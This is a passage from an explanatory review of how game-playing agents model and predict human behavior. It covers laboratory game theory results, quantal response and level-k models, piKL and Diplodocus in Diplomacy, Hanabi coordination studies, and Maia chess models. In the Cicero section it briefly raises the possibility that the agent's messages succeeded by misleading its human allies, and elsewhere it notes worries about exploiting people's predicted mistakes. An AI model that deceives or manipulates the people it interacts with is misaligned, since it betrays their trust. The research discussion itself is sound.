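A training population covers a person if it includes play similar enough to that person's for the agent to respond well. In two-player zero-sum games, gaps in coverage often do little harm, because a person who does something strange has usually made a mistake. Amateurs who play ordinary Go lose to KataGo despite its weakness. A gap becomes serious when someone searches for it, as Wang and colleagues did. In a cooperative game, a partner's unexpected behavior can lose the team points even when no one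 is looking for a weakness.

Gaps can also mislead an agent that adapts during play. Suppose a caller in the earlier betting game trains against a population in which half the bettors never bluff and half bluff with every worthless hand. Bettors who always bluff never check, so after one check the caller can infer that this bettor never bluffs. From then on, the caller's best response is to fold to every bet.

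Now the caller meets a person who bluffs with four worthless hands out of five (B = 0.4). Because this person checks only about one hand in ten, the caller's training soon leads it to the wrong conclusion, and it starts folding every time. It then earns 0.1 coins a hand, less than the 0.25 it would earn by ignoring its opponent and playing the equilibrium policy. Calling every bet would earn 0.4.

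This gap is easy to fix. A bluffing rate is a single number between two known limits, so a designer can fill the population with bettors spread evenly between them. Human habits in larger games do not vary along a scale that anyone can specify in advance. The first Overcooked populations varied in skill and conventions, which did not cover a preference for tomatoes.

Designers can add the kinds of partners a population lacks, but they often learn what is missing by thinking about people or watching them. Strouse and colleagues included weak partners so that their agent could help people who are still learning, and other researchers called for partners with unusual preferences after imagining a person who dislikes onions. Strouse and colleagues warn that researchers' own biases can affect which partners they choose by hand. They add that if a game's rewards fit badly with how people approach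 it, their method may produce poor partners, "as would any method without access to human data." Each new kind of partner added for such reasons gives the system a little information about people, as the professionals' bet sizes did for Libratus.

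## Laboratory studies of how people depart from equilibrium

A designer who wants a population of artificial players to cover real people has to know how people differ from self-play agents. Economists and psychologists in behavioral game theory have studied this for decades by paying volunteers to play small games whose equilibria are easy to calculate. Camerer (1997), in *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory*, asked whether game theory is meant to describe actual choices, and remarked that theorists had done much of their work while largely ignoring that question.

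Some departures are errors that any limited player might make, so a restricted AI could perhaps reproduce them by weakening copies of itself. Others depend on things people bring from outside the game, such as a sense of fairness.

### Four experiments

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) asked each person in groups of 15 to 18 to write down a number from 0 to 100. In four of the groups, the person closest to two-thirds of the average won 20 German marks, about $13. Two-thirds of the average can't exceed 66.7, so nobody has a good reason to guess higher. If everybody works this out, nobody should guess above 44.4, and the same reasoning continues down to zero, which is the only equilibrium.

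In the first round, the average guess was 36.73. Nobody chose zero, and 10% of the players chose numbers above 67. Two-thirds of the average is about 24.5, so the equilibrium guess of zero would have missed by about as much as a guess of 49. When Nagel changed the fraction to one half, the average fell to 27.05, so the players were responding to the rules and not just picking numbers at random. Over four rounds the guesses moved toward zero, but the depth of reasoning did not increase. In every round, the most common pattern was about two steps of reasoning from a starting point, which after the first round was the previous round's average.

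The minimax theorem's guarantee does not apply here because the game has many players. A program that played the equilibrium from the start would usually lose the prize to ordinary people.

*Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) describes ten games that people play much as theory predicts, and changes to the payoffs that make people depart from the predictions. One of the games is a version of matching pennies in which the row player chooses top or bottom and the column player chooses left or right. The row player gets 80 cents and the column player 40 if the choices are top and left or bottom and right. Otherwise the amounts are reversed. In the experiment, 48% of row players chose top, close to the equilibrium rate of one half.

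Goeree and Holt then raised the row player's payoff for top and left from 80 cents to $3.20 and changed nothing else. In equilibrium, the row player should still choose top half the time, because the column player's payoffs are the same as before and that rate keeps the column player indifferent. In the experiment, 96% of row players chose top. The column players came much closer to equilibrium, with 16% choosing left compared with the predicted 12.5%.

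The row players earned more by departing from the equilibrium. Against column players who chose left 16% of the time, top earned 84.8 cents on average and bottom earned 73.6. Equilibrium play would have earned 79.2 cents, about 5 cents less than the row players actually averaged. A column player who knew how the row players behaved could also have earned more. Against row players who chose top 96% of the time, equilibrium play would have earned 73.8 cents on average, and always choosing right would have earned 78.4.

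In the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues first studied in 1982, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Responders who care only about money should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer the smallest possible amount. Proposers usually offer 40% to 50% of the sum, and responders refuse offers of around 20% about half the time. A proposer who offers $2 out of $10 can therefore expect to keep about $4 on average, less than the $5 they would almost always get from an equal split.

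The fourth experiment tests pure coordination. Thomas Schelling, the economist who introduced the idea of focal points, asked people to name heads or tails and try to match a partner they couldn't talk to. Of 42 people, 36 said heads, though nothing in the payoffs distinguishes heads from tails. Two people drawn at random from the 42 would match about 75% of the time, compared with half the time if each flipped a coin. Nagel cites a later study by Judith Mehta and colleagues, which suggests that people coordinate either by reasoning about what others will do or by picking a focal point.

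### Errors that depend on their cost

A Nash equilibrium assumes that each player always chooses a best response, however small the advantage. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, describe a more realistic assumption, that people become more likely to make an error as the error becomes less costly. The usual formula, called quantal response, gives the probability of action a as

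P(a) = exp(λ·u(a)) / [sum over every action b of exp(λ·u(b))],

where u(a) is the average payoff the player expects from a. The number λ measures how sensitive the player is to differences in payoff. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the player approaches a perfect best response. If payoffs are in cents and λ = 0.1, a player picks the better of two actions 73% of the time when it pays 10 cents more, and 95% of the time when it pays 30 cents more.

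In a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, every player responds in this noisy way to the noisy play of the others. This accounts for part of what happened in Goeree and Holt's game. Column players sometimes choose left by mistake, which makes top more profitable, so row players choose it more often. With payoffs in cents and λ = 0.05, row players choose top 82% of the time in equilibrium and column players choose left 22% of the time. The direction is right, but no value of λ raises the share of row players choosing top above about 85%, and Goeree and Holt observed 96%.

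A fitted λ also doesn't carry over automatically between games. Dividing every payoff by 100 leaves the Nash equilibrium unchanged but changes the predicted amount of error, so someone who switches from cents to dollars must multiply λ by 100 to compensate. Real differences in stakes are harder to correct for, because people may not respond to them in proportion.

### Limited steps of reasoning

Level-k models assume that people stop reasoning early. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best response to level 1, and so on. In the guessing game, random guesses average 50, so a level-1 player guesses two-thirds of that, or 33.3, a level-2 player guesses 22.2 and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. Nagel sorted guesses into intervals around these numbers and intervals between them. In the games with fractions of two-thirds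 and one half, almost half of the first guesses fell into the intervals for levels 1 and 2, and only 6% to 10% were at level 3 or above.

Level-k reasoning also fits play in the altered matching pennies game well. A level-1 row player assumes a random opponent, expects to earn 180 cents on average from top and 60 from bottom, and so chooses top. A level-2 column player expects this and chooses right. Most of Goeree and Holt's players made these choices.

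Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong changed one assumption in their cognitive hierarchy model of 2004. Their level-2 players don't think that everyone else is at level 1. They expect a mixture of level-0 and level-1 players, in the same relative proportions as in the population. The proportions follow a Poisson distribution, which gives the share of players at level k as

f(k) = e^(−τ)·τ^k / k!,

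where τ is the average number of reasoning steps. Camerer and colleagues recommended τ = 1.5, for which about 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2.

A level-2 player in the guessing game then reasons as follows:

- Level 1 is 1.5 times as common as level 0, so 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% are at level 1.
- Their average guess is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40.
- Two-thirds of 40 is 26.7.

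This model predicts an average guess of about 33.5 for the whole population. Wright and Leyton-Brown re-estimated τ from ten published datasets and got a much lower value, between 0.51 and 0.59. That would put more than half of the players at level 0 and predict an average guess of about 42.5. Nagel's average of 36.73 lies between the two predictions, and the model reproduces it with a τ of about 1.1. None of the ten datasets came from Nagel's game, so the disagreement suggests that how deeply people reason depends on the game.

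Yet even a poor estimate of τ is useful. A program using τ = 1.5 would choose 22.3, and one using τ = 0.55 would choose 28.3. Both are within four points of 24.5, the number that would have won, while a program that played the equilibrium would miss it by 24.5.

### Prediction contests

Wright and Leyton-Brown compared several such models on 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games. They fitted each model's parameters on some games and scored its predictions on others. In 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that somebody had chosen, so the equilibrium prediction would have scored zero. They therefore added the assumption that players sometimes choose at random. For games with several equilibria, they calculated the score of the one that, in hindsight, best predicted the results.

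Even with this advantage, equilibrium predicted significantly worse than the strongest behavioral model on the pooled data and on six of the ten separate datasets. The strongest published model combined noisy responses with limited steps of reasoning. Models with only one of these features did worse, and neither feature alone was consistently better. Wright and Leyton-Brown then found that a simpler combination, the quantal cognitive hierarchy, predicted better still.

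These models all need a starting point, because every higher level responds to level 0. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) focuses on that starting point, partly because a substantial fraction of people seem not to reason about the other player at all. These people don't necessarily choose at random. They may look for the action with the highest possible payoff or the one whose worst result is least bad. They may also look for the outcome in which the two players' payoffs are closest to equal or have the largest total. Replacing random choice with simple rules like these improves predictions substantially.

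Neural networks can learn such rules from data. Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Deep Learning for Predicting Human Strategic Behavior*, built a network called GameNet that takes a table of both players' payoffs and predicts how often people will choose each row. Changing the order of the rows or columns doesn't affect the prediction, so the network needs less data. The first part of the network predicts level-0 behavior, and the second part adds steps of reasoning about the opponent. GameNet predicted significantly better than the previous best model, which used rules written by experts.

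d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025), in *ElementaryNet*, proved that the first part of GameNet can already carry out strategic reasoning, so the division between its two parts was misleading. They designed a replacement that can't do this. It first reduces the two players' payoffs in each outcome to a single number, such as their sum or difference. After that step, the network has too little information to work out both what the opponent will do and what the best response would be.

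d'Eon and colleagues tested the network on 26,553 choices in 366 games from 12 studies. Used alone, it predicted worse than a two-number model whose level-0 players choose at random. When they added one step of noisy reasoning about the opponent, it did as well as GameNet. People in these experiments evidently do think about the other player, and a model that leaves this out will predict them poorly. The simple rules also mattered. When d'Eon and colleagues tried pairs of rules as the starting point for a smaller model, no pair did better than one of which half was the preference for equal payoffs.

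Economists have also used machine learning to improve their own models. Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang (2019), in *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, trained an algorithm on past experiments and examined the games where it predicted play correctly but existing models did not. This led them to add one parameter for risk aversion to a level-1 model. They then used an algorithm to generate new games and found that a decision tree that picks one of two economic models for each game predicted play even better. The 12 studies that d'Eon and colleagues used include 8,250 choices in 200 games from this work.

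### The largest study of matrix games

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, collected far more data than earlier studies. They generated 2,416 games in which each player has two choices, and recorded 93,460 decisions by 4,673 people in the United States. Each person played 20 different games, each against a new partner, and saw no results until the end.

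Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict choices directly from the payoffs and used it as the benchmark for other models. A model's "completeness" is its improvement over random guessing as a share of the network's improvement. The table combines these scores with squared errors from the study's preprint (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024).

| Model | Squared error | Completeness |
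|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.0875 | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.1625 | 22% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 0.0269 | 76.5% |
| One step of reasoning, with noise and risk aversion | 0.0218 | 82% |
| Two steps, with noise, risk aversion and beliefs about the other player's noise | 0.0182 | 86% |
| Steps and noise that a network sets for each game | 0.0096 | 97% |
| Neural network | 0.0073 | 100% |

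By squared error, equilibrium did worse than random guessing because it often predicts that everybody will do the same thing. If 70% of people choose A, predicting that everybody will gives a squared error of 0.09, while predicting 50% gives only 0.04. Equilibrium still gets 22% for completeness because Zhu and colleagues scored it only by how well its predictions rise and fall with people's choices.

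Quantal response equilibrium, with one fitted parameter, closes about three-quarters of the gap between random guessing and the network. Adding a parameter for risk aversion and using a different account of reasoning closes a few more percentage points. To go further, Zhu and colleagues had to let the amount of noise differ from game to game. People made more errors in games that require more steps of reasoning or have more variable payoffs, and fewer in games where one equilibrium gives both players their highest payoff. They also took longer to decide in games that scored higher on a complexity index built from such features, although the correlation was weak (r = 0.21). The features explained only about a third of the variation in the network's noise estimates.

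Three features of this study make the generic models look better than they would in other settings. Zhu and colleagues left out games with no equilibrium in fixed choices, so the study includes nothing like matching pennies or bluffing in poker. They also showed people only payoffs and neutral labels, which excluded most of the context that might matter to them. Participants got no feedback, so the results describe only how people play a game the first time they see it. Zhu and colleagues note that in real interactions, the outcomes and the other person's intentions are often ambiguous.

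Kolumbus and Noti (2019), in *Neural Networks for Predicting Human Interactions in Repeated Games*, used neural networks to predict individual players' next moves in repeated games that were not in the training data. The networks were more accurate than established models from behavioral economics. Information about the payoffs was important when only a few of a player's moves were available, as when a program starts playing a new opponent.

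### Centaur

The broadest attempt to predict human choices is Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented in 2025 in *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition*. They fine-tuned a large language model from Meta on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than existing cognitive models did, and it also predicted choices in some new kinds of experiment.

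Critics dispute the claim that Centaur is a model of human cognition. The reply *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanisms of thought and is a step toward a unified model of behavior without cognition. It adds that the same method could fit data that had nothing to do with minds or people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that if researchers compared only outputs, a system that thinks like a person and one that doesn't would get the same score. It also argues that Centaur's developers do not defend their assumption that similar behavior implies a similar process.

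Both objections are reasonable criticisms of a scientific theory, but they do little to ease concerns about manipulation. Someone who wants to exploit people's mistakes needs to predict them, and the predictions don't have to come from a faithful model of the mind. Centaur is also very different from a restricted AI. The model it was built from had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so its success doesn't show what a machine could work out without people.

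### Which departures self-play could produce

Self-play can already produce quantal response. Many developers add a bonus for unpredictability during training, as Straka and colleagues did for their Generals.io agent. Suppose that an agent chooses its probabilities s(a) to maximize

[sum over a of s(a)·u(a)] − (1/λ)·[sum over a of s(a)·ln s(a)].

The first part is the average payoff and the second is the bonus, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. At the maximum, u(a) − (1/λ)·ln s(a) must be the same for every action, because otherwise the agent could gain by moving probability from one action to another. So s(a) is proportional to exp(λ·u(a)), which is the quantal response formula. If two copies of the agent train against each other with this bonus and their strategies stop changing, they have reached a quantal response equilibrium.

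Developers usually keep the bonus small, or shrink it during training, because they want an agent that plays close to a Nash equilibrium. If they left it large, the agent would often make mistakes that lose little and rarely make ones that lose a lot, as people do. In games like those of Zhu and colleagues, such an agent could predict people much better than a stronger one, and training it would require no human games. But self-play doesn't show how large the bonus should be, and Zhu and colleagues fitted that number to people's choices.

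Self-play also produces something like the levels of reasoning. If an agent starts random and each new version learns the best response to the last, the versions are level 0, level 1, level 2 and so on. In the guessing game they would guess 50, 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8, approaching zero. A designer could save these versions and train a final agent against all of them, as in Fictitious Co-Play.

How well this works depends on the level at which the designer stops. An agent that expects equal numbers of players from levels 0 to 3 would guess about 20, which is close to the winning 24.5. If the designer saved levels 0 to 10, the agent would guess about 9. Nothing in the game's rules favors stopping at level 3. The designer would stop there because people rarely reason further, which Nagel learned by observing them. This is very little information, and a program could learn much of it by seeing the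 average after one round.

Fairness is different because noise can't explain it. Under quantal response, a responder who cares only about money accepts a positive offer more than half the time for any λ above zero. Refusing half of all $2 offers would require λ = 0, but a responder with λ = 0 would also refuse half of all equal splits, which people almost never refuse.

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model in 1999 that fits much better. In it, a person's satisfaction is the money they receive minus α for each dollar by which the other person is ahead, with a separate term for when they are ahead themselves. With α = 1/3, an offer of $2 out of $10 is worth 2 − (1/3) × 6 = 0, the same as refusing, so a noisy responder refuses it half the time. An equal split is worth $5, and with λ = 1 the responder accepts it more than 99% of the time.

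The fairness model needs only one more number, but the harder step was noticing that people give up money to avoid an unequal split. A program can calculate the difference between two payoffs as easily as their sum, but the calculation doesn't show which one people care about more. Self-play might produce refusals if the copies met repeatedly and remembered each other, because refusing low offers would then lead to better ones. In a single meeting between strangers, self-play eliminates refusals because refusing always loses money.

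People's tendency to choose heads over tails is even harder to learn through self-play, because heads is a focal point and nothing in the payoffs favors it. A machine could still learn it from a few examples or from a partner it plays with repeatedly.

Labels can affect people even when their interests are strictly opposed. The two roles in ordinary matching pennies are equivalent, because relabeling one player's choices turns one role into the other. Yet *Edgar Allan Poe's riddle* (2011), a study of framing in repeated matching pennies, found that players trying to match had an advantage, which an agent could not predict from the payoffs alone.

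## How much human data is enough

A program with strategic skill but no information about people can learn some facts about them from little data. In the guessing game, it can learn most of what it needs to know about how deeply people reason from the average of a single round. It needs far more data to learn habits that vary from one situation to the next. Researchers have given strong programs anything from a handful of human games to millions, and the benefit has depended on both the number of games and how each program used them.

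### Planning with a human anchor

AlphaStar's developers used a human anchor during training. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, use one when a program plans its next move. Their method, piKL, looks for an equilibrium among players who want high payoffs but also want to stay close to human habits. Each player chooses a policy π to maximize

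[average payoff of π] − λ · KL(π ‖ τ).

The anchor τ is a policy cloned from human games. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from it:

KL(π ‖ τ) = [sum over every action a of π(a) · ln(π(a)/τ(a))].

It is zero when the two policies are identical and large when π often takes actions that people rarely take. λ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the anchor.

The calculation runs in rounds. Let Q(a) be the average payoff that action a would have earned so far against the other players' choices. In the form that Bakhtin and colleagues use, the player then picks each action with probability

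π(a) proportional to exp( (Q(a) + λ · ln τ(a)) / (κ + λ) ).

κ makes the early rounds more random and shrinks toward zero over later rounds. Once it is negligible, the formula reduces to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), which is the human habit multiplied by a factor that grows with the payoff.

Suppose people choose action A 80% of the time and action B 20% of the time, although B gives 1 point and A gives none. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.8 for A and 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.544 for B, so the player chooses B 40% of the time. In an early round with κ = 1, it would choose B 45% of the time. Always choosing B would earn 1 point with a penalty of ln(1/0.2) = 1.61, for a total of −0.61. Copying people exactly earns 0.20 with no penalty. Choosing B 40% of the time earns 0.40 with a penalty of 0.11, for a total of about 0.30, the highest possible.

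| λ | Chance of B, human anchor | Chance of B, uniform anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 52% |
| 1 | 40% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 88% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The last column uses an anchor that gives both actions the same probability. This anchor cancels out of the formula, leaving exp(Q(a)/λ), the quantal response rule, with 1/λ as the sensitivity to payoffs. A program can produce that kind of noise by self-play, but it can't produce the 80% and the 20%, so the information about people comes from the anchor.

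Jacob and colleagues prove that a larger λ keeps the policy closer to the anchor, and that in a two-player zero-sum game the result is an approximate Nash equilibrium, with an error that λ controls. A program can therefore give up a limited amount of safety to play more like a person.

### Chess, Go and Diplomacy

The tree search in chess and Go programs like AlphaZero already works roughly this way, balancing its estimates of each move's value against a starting policy. A single constant sets how much weight the starting policy gets. Jacob and colleagues used policies cloned from human play as the starting policy. For chess, they used three models from the Maia family, each trained on roughly 10 million online games by players in one rating band. For Go, they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games. The table gives the percentage of human moves that each version predicted correctly.

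| Players | Cloned policy alone | Best search setting | Weakest pull tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

A moderate amount of search improved prediction, and in chess it helped more with stronger players, who presumably plan further ahead. With a weak anchor, the search found good moves that people don't play, and prediction fell below that of the cloned policy. The versions that predicted people better than the cloned policy also played much better, and some won more than 90% of games against it.

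Adding planning to the cloned policies improved accuracy by at most about one percentage point, because the policies had already learned most of what could be learned from the records. It improved strength far more. Cloned policies tend to play worse than the strong people they imitate, and planning made up much of the difference without making the play less human.

Results in Diplomacy were similar. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders as accurately as the cloned policy and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that policy. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without an anchor and predicted human orders about 6% better. The networks that proposed orders and evaluated positions had also learned from human games, so the anchor was not the only human influence.

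Jacob and colleagues then tested how well agents trained mainly by self-play predicted people. DORA, which trained without human data, predicted 29.1% of the orders that people gave their units. A related agent that began with human games and then trained by self-play predicted 37.8%. They describe both results as poor, but a unit has 26 legal orders on average, so DORA's predictions were much better than chance. People often choose strategically good orders, and an agent can learn those without seeing a person play.

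### Diplodocus

Bakhtin and colleagues used the idea in training. Their agent, Diplodocus, learned by self-play much as DORA did, but the players in its training games found their equilibria with piKL, using the same human anchor throughout. It therefore learned how good a position is when the players go on to play like capable humans.

Diplodocus also replaces the single λ with a range, because people differ in how far they follow habit and how far they calculate. When it plans, it assumes that each player has a λ drawn from values between 0.0001 and 0.1, and it works out how such a mixed group would play. It then chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001, which puts almost all the weight on payoff. The other players don't know which type it is, so it can model them as following habit while giving habit little weight in its own choices. On the first turn it uses larger values so that its openings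 resemble human ones.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in 50 games each, with 62 people ranging from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was an agent but not which one. The people received hourly pay so that they had no financial reason to collude. The ranks below cover the 43 players, both people and agents, that played at least five games.

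| Agent | Human data in training | Average score | Rank by Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Anchor, with a stronger pull | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchor, with a weaker pull | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to a cloned policy | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points, and Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the results do not prove Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is 14 points, nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. An equal share of the score would be 14.3%, so DORA, which used no human data, did about as well as an average participant. Human data roughly doubled that score. BRBot, which used the cloned policy in the simplest way, also achieved most of that gain.

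Three expert players then judged the agents from anonymized games. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, and all three most wanted to cooperate with a version of Diplodocus. Scores alone could not have shown this preference, which matters in a game where players choose their allies.

### Cicero

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, plays Diplomacy, including the negotiation. Its dataset was much larger. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues used 125,261 games from an online site, of which 40,408 included dialogue, with nearly 13 million messages in total. They used this data to adapt a language model that had already learned English from a far larger body of text. During a game, Cicero's planner uses the conversations to infer what the other players believe and intend, and the language model writes messages that serve the resulting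 plan.

Cicero played 40 games against people in an anonymous online league. According to Meta AI's *AI at Meta presents Cicero*, it averaged more than double the human players' score and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

Those games don't show how much of Cicero's score came from talking, because no version of Cicero played the same strategy in silence at the same tables. Diplodocus, which can't send messages, earned nearly twice an equal share in the silent game, so planning with a human anchor may account for much of Cicero's success. The score also doesn't show whether Cicero's messages helped by informing its allies honestly or by misleading them. A restricted AI couldn't have sent those messages, because self-play doesn't teach English.

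### Hanabi with many games and with few

In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), Hu, Wu and colleagues applied piKL to Hanabi using about 235,000 two-player games from an online board game site. Those games averaged 15.9 points. A policy cloned from them predicted 63.6% of human moves and scored 19.7 when paired with a copy of itself.

To improve on the clone, Hu and colleagues first ran piKL with different values of λ to generate 250,000 new games played by simulated players, who ranged from ordinary to very strong but all kept roughly human habits. They trained a model on these games, then trained an agent to be the best partner for that model, with a penalty for moving away from the cloned policy. During play, the agent also searches ahead to avoid disastrous mistakes in unfamiliar positions.

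In the first experiment, 56 testers each played one game with a human expert, one with this agent, called piKL3, and one with a simpler agent trained as the best partner for the original clone. The partners were anonymous. A team that lost all its lives scored zero.

| Testers | With a human expert | With the simpler agent | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
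| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

The programs did better than human experts at playing with strangers of mixed ability, although the standard errors are large, often more than 2 points within a group. Experts did much better with each other than with either program. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts share a few well-known sets of conventions and tend to play on sites other than the one that supplied the data. Even 235,000 games can be too few if they don't represent the people a program will play with.

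In a second experiment, experts played repeatedly with both agents and averaged 22.2 points with piKL3 and 21.2 with the simpler agent (p = 0.097). Hu and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it needs large amounts of data.

The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* gives the most direct comparison of data sizes. Its developers trained several agents on the 1,858 two-player Hanabi games they released and one on all 101,096. They scored each agent by pairing it with simulated human players built from the full set. They also measured how well the agents predicted moves in human games that the simulated players had not learned from. The last column gives the prediction error, where lower is better.

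| Agent | Human games | Score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 0 | 10.2 | 12.60 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 0 | 21.0 | 1.33 |
| Cloned policy | 1,858 | 2.1 | 0.86 |
| Cloned policy improved by anchored self-play | 1,858 | 12.8 | 0.96 |
| Best partner for the small clone | 1,858 | 19.4 | 10.82 |
| Best partner for the full clone | 101,096 | 22.6 | 5.00 |
| Simulated human players | 101,096 | 22.8 | 0.54 |

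A small sample of human games helped more with predicting people than with playing alongside them. The policy cloned from 1,858 games predicted people better than off-belief learning did, but was a terrible partner because it lost all its lives in positions it hadn't seen. The best agent that used the small sample scored 1.6 points less than off-belief learning, which used no human games. With 54 times as much data, the same method gained 3.2 points and overtook off-belief learning. That comparison somewhat favors the full-data agent, since its test partners had learned from the same games.

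The table also shows that coordination and prediction are different skills. The agents trained to be a clone's best partner were good teammates but very poor predictors of human moves, because their training rewarded moves that suited a human-like partner rather than moves a human would make.

In the three-player game, the same method scored 11.9 with 1,221 human games and 18.8 with 46,525. The developers also tested a kind of human information that was easier to supply, a written description of the players' conventions. They gave it to DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training in Hanabi, and its two-player score rose from 5.4 to 9.9. This test covered only 100 games, and the description made almost no difference with three players.

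### Chess players by rating

Chess has the largest public supply of recorded human decisions, and its players have ratings, so researchers can compare models of players in general, of players at one level, and of one person. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, which uses the same kind of network as AlphaZero but learns to predict the next human move instead of the best one. Each version learned from players in a single rating band. Maia predicted amateurs' moves far better than the strongest chess engines did.

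A single model with a skill setting works better than separate models for each skill level. The model in *Maia-2* (2024) takes both players' ratings as input, and it predicted moves better than the original Maia models for ratings of 1100 and 1900 in almost all combinations of ratings. In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues trained Maia-3 on online blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025. On a test set of 884,049 positions, it reached 57.1% accuracy, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 53.7% for OpenAI's general language model GPT-3.5. Human text evidently includes enough chess to teach a good deal about how people play it, so a restricted AI that learned from ordinary writing would already have a model of chess players.

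Monroe and colleagues suggest that move-prediction accuracy levels off at around 50% for weak and intermediate players. These players' moves are simple, but the same person may choose differently in the same position, and more data would not remove that uncertainty. Giving a small version of the model the previous seven positions as well as the current one raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, mostly for weaker players. They attribute this to information about the player in the recent moves.

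Stronger players are more consistent but harder to predict, and strategic skill is more useful for predicting them. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) had the chess engine Stockfish evaluate Maia-3's 16 most likely moves in each position, then trained a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities accordingly. This hardly changed the predictions for players rated 2500 to 2800, but it raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% for blitz players rated above 3000. Neither Maia-3 nor Stockfish could have done this alone, since Maia-3 misses calculations that such players make and an engine's evaluations don't show which moves people would consider.

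In the raw records of games above 3000, 76% to 98% of the examples came from programs or accounts the site had flagged for breaking its rules. Carlson excluded them, which left only 105 verified human players in the test at that level.

Some human errors depend on circumstances that the position on the board doesn't show. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) gave a model information about the players' clocks. The model predicted moves 1.3 percentage points better than Maia-3 overall and 4.9 points better when a player was nearly out of time. Scrambling the clock information removed most of the gain under time pressure. An agent could learn to manage a clock through self-play, but it would not learn how people blunder when they are short of time.

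### One player's habits

*Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) improved predictions for particular people by continuing Maia's training on their games. This required about 5,000 games from each person, and fewer than 1% of players on the site Lichess have played that many. With 1,000 games, the personalized model did worse than the general one.

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, reduced the requirement to 20 games. They first trained Maia-2 on the individual styles of many frequent players, called prototypes. For a new person, a second network finds the prototypes whose play is most similar, and a blend of their profiles becomes the starting point. Training on the person's own games then adjusts the profile. The table gives the percentage of moves predicted correctly for people who were not among the prototypes.

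| Model | 20 games from the player | 500 games from the player |
|---|---|---|
| Skill setting only | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| Skill setting adjusted to the player | 51.9 | 52.0 |
| Profile that starts from similar players | 53.2 | 53.7 |

Most of the benefit of an individual profile came from the player's first 20 games, and the next 480 added less than half a point of accuracy. But the method relies on a lot of data from other people. Each prototype can contribute about 2,500 games, so 1,100 prototypes represent up to 2.75 million. When Tang and colleagues skipped the prototype step, 500 games from the player improved accuracy by only half a point.

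A player's style can be enough to identify them without making their moves much easier to predict. In a separate test, the network picked the right player out of 1,100 with 89% accuracy from about 20 games, but a profile based on that many games improved move prediction by less than 2 points. For the strongest players, Carlson found that a personal style profile helped even less, by about 0.2 points.

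*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) objects that accuracy counts only a model's first guess and ignores how a person's choices vary. Tang and colleagues also report a measure that uses the model's probabilities for all moves, and by that measure the gain is still modest. The skill setting left as much uncertainty as a choice among 4.5 equally likely moves, and the profile from 20 games reduced that to 4.3.

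### Psychological theory in place of data

Psychological theories can also substitute for behavioral data. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) studied choices between pairs of gambles, with no opponent. They used BEAST, a psychological model that combines a gamble's expected value with four human tendencies, such as assuming the worst outcome and avoiding immediate regret, to predict choices on about 100,000 invented problems. They trained a neural network to reproduce those predictions, then trained it further on real human choices.

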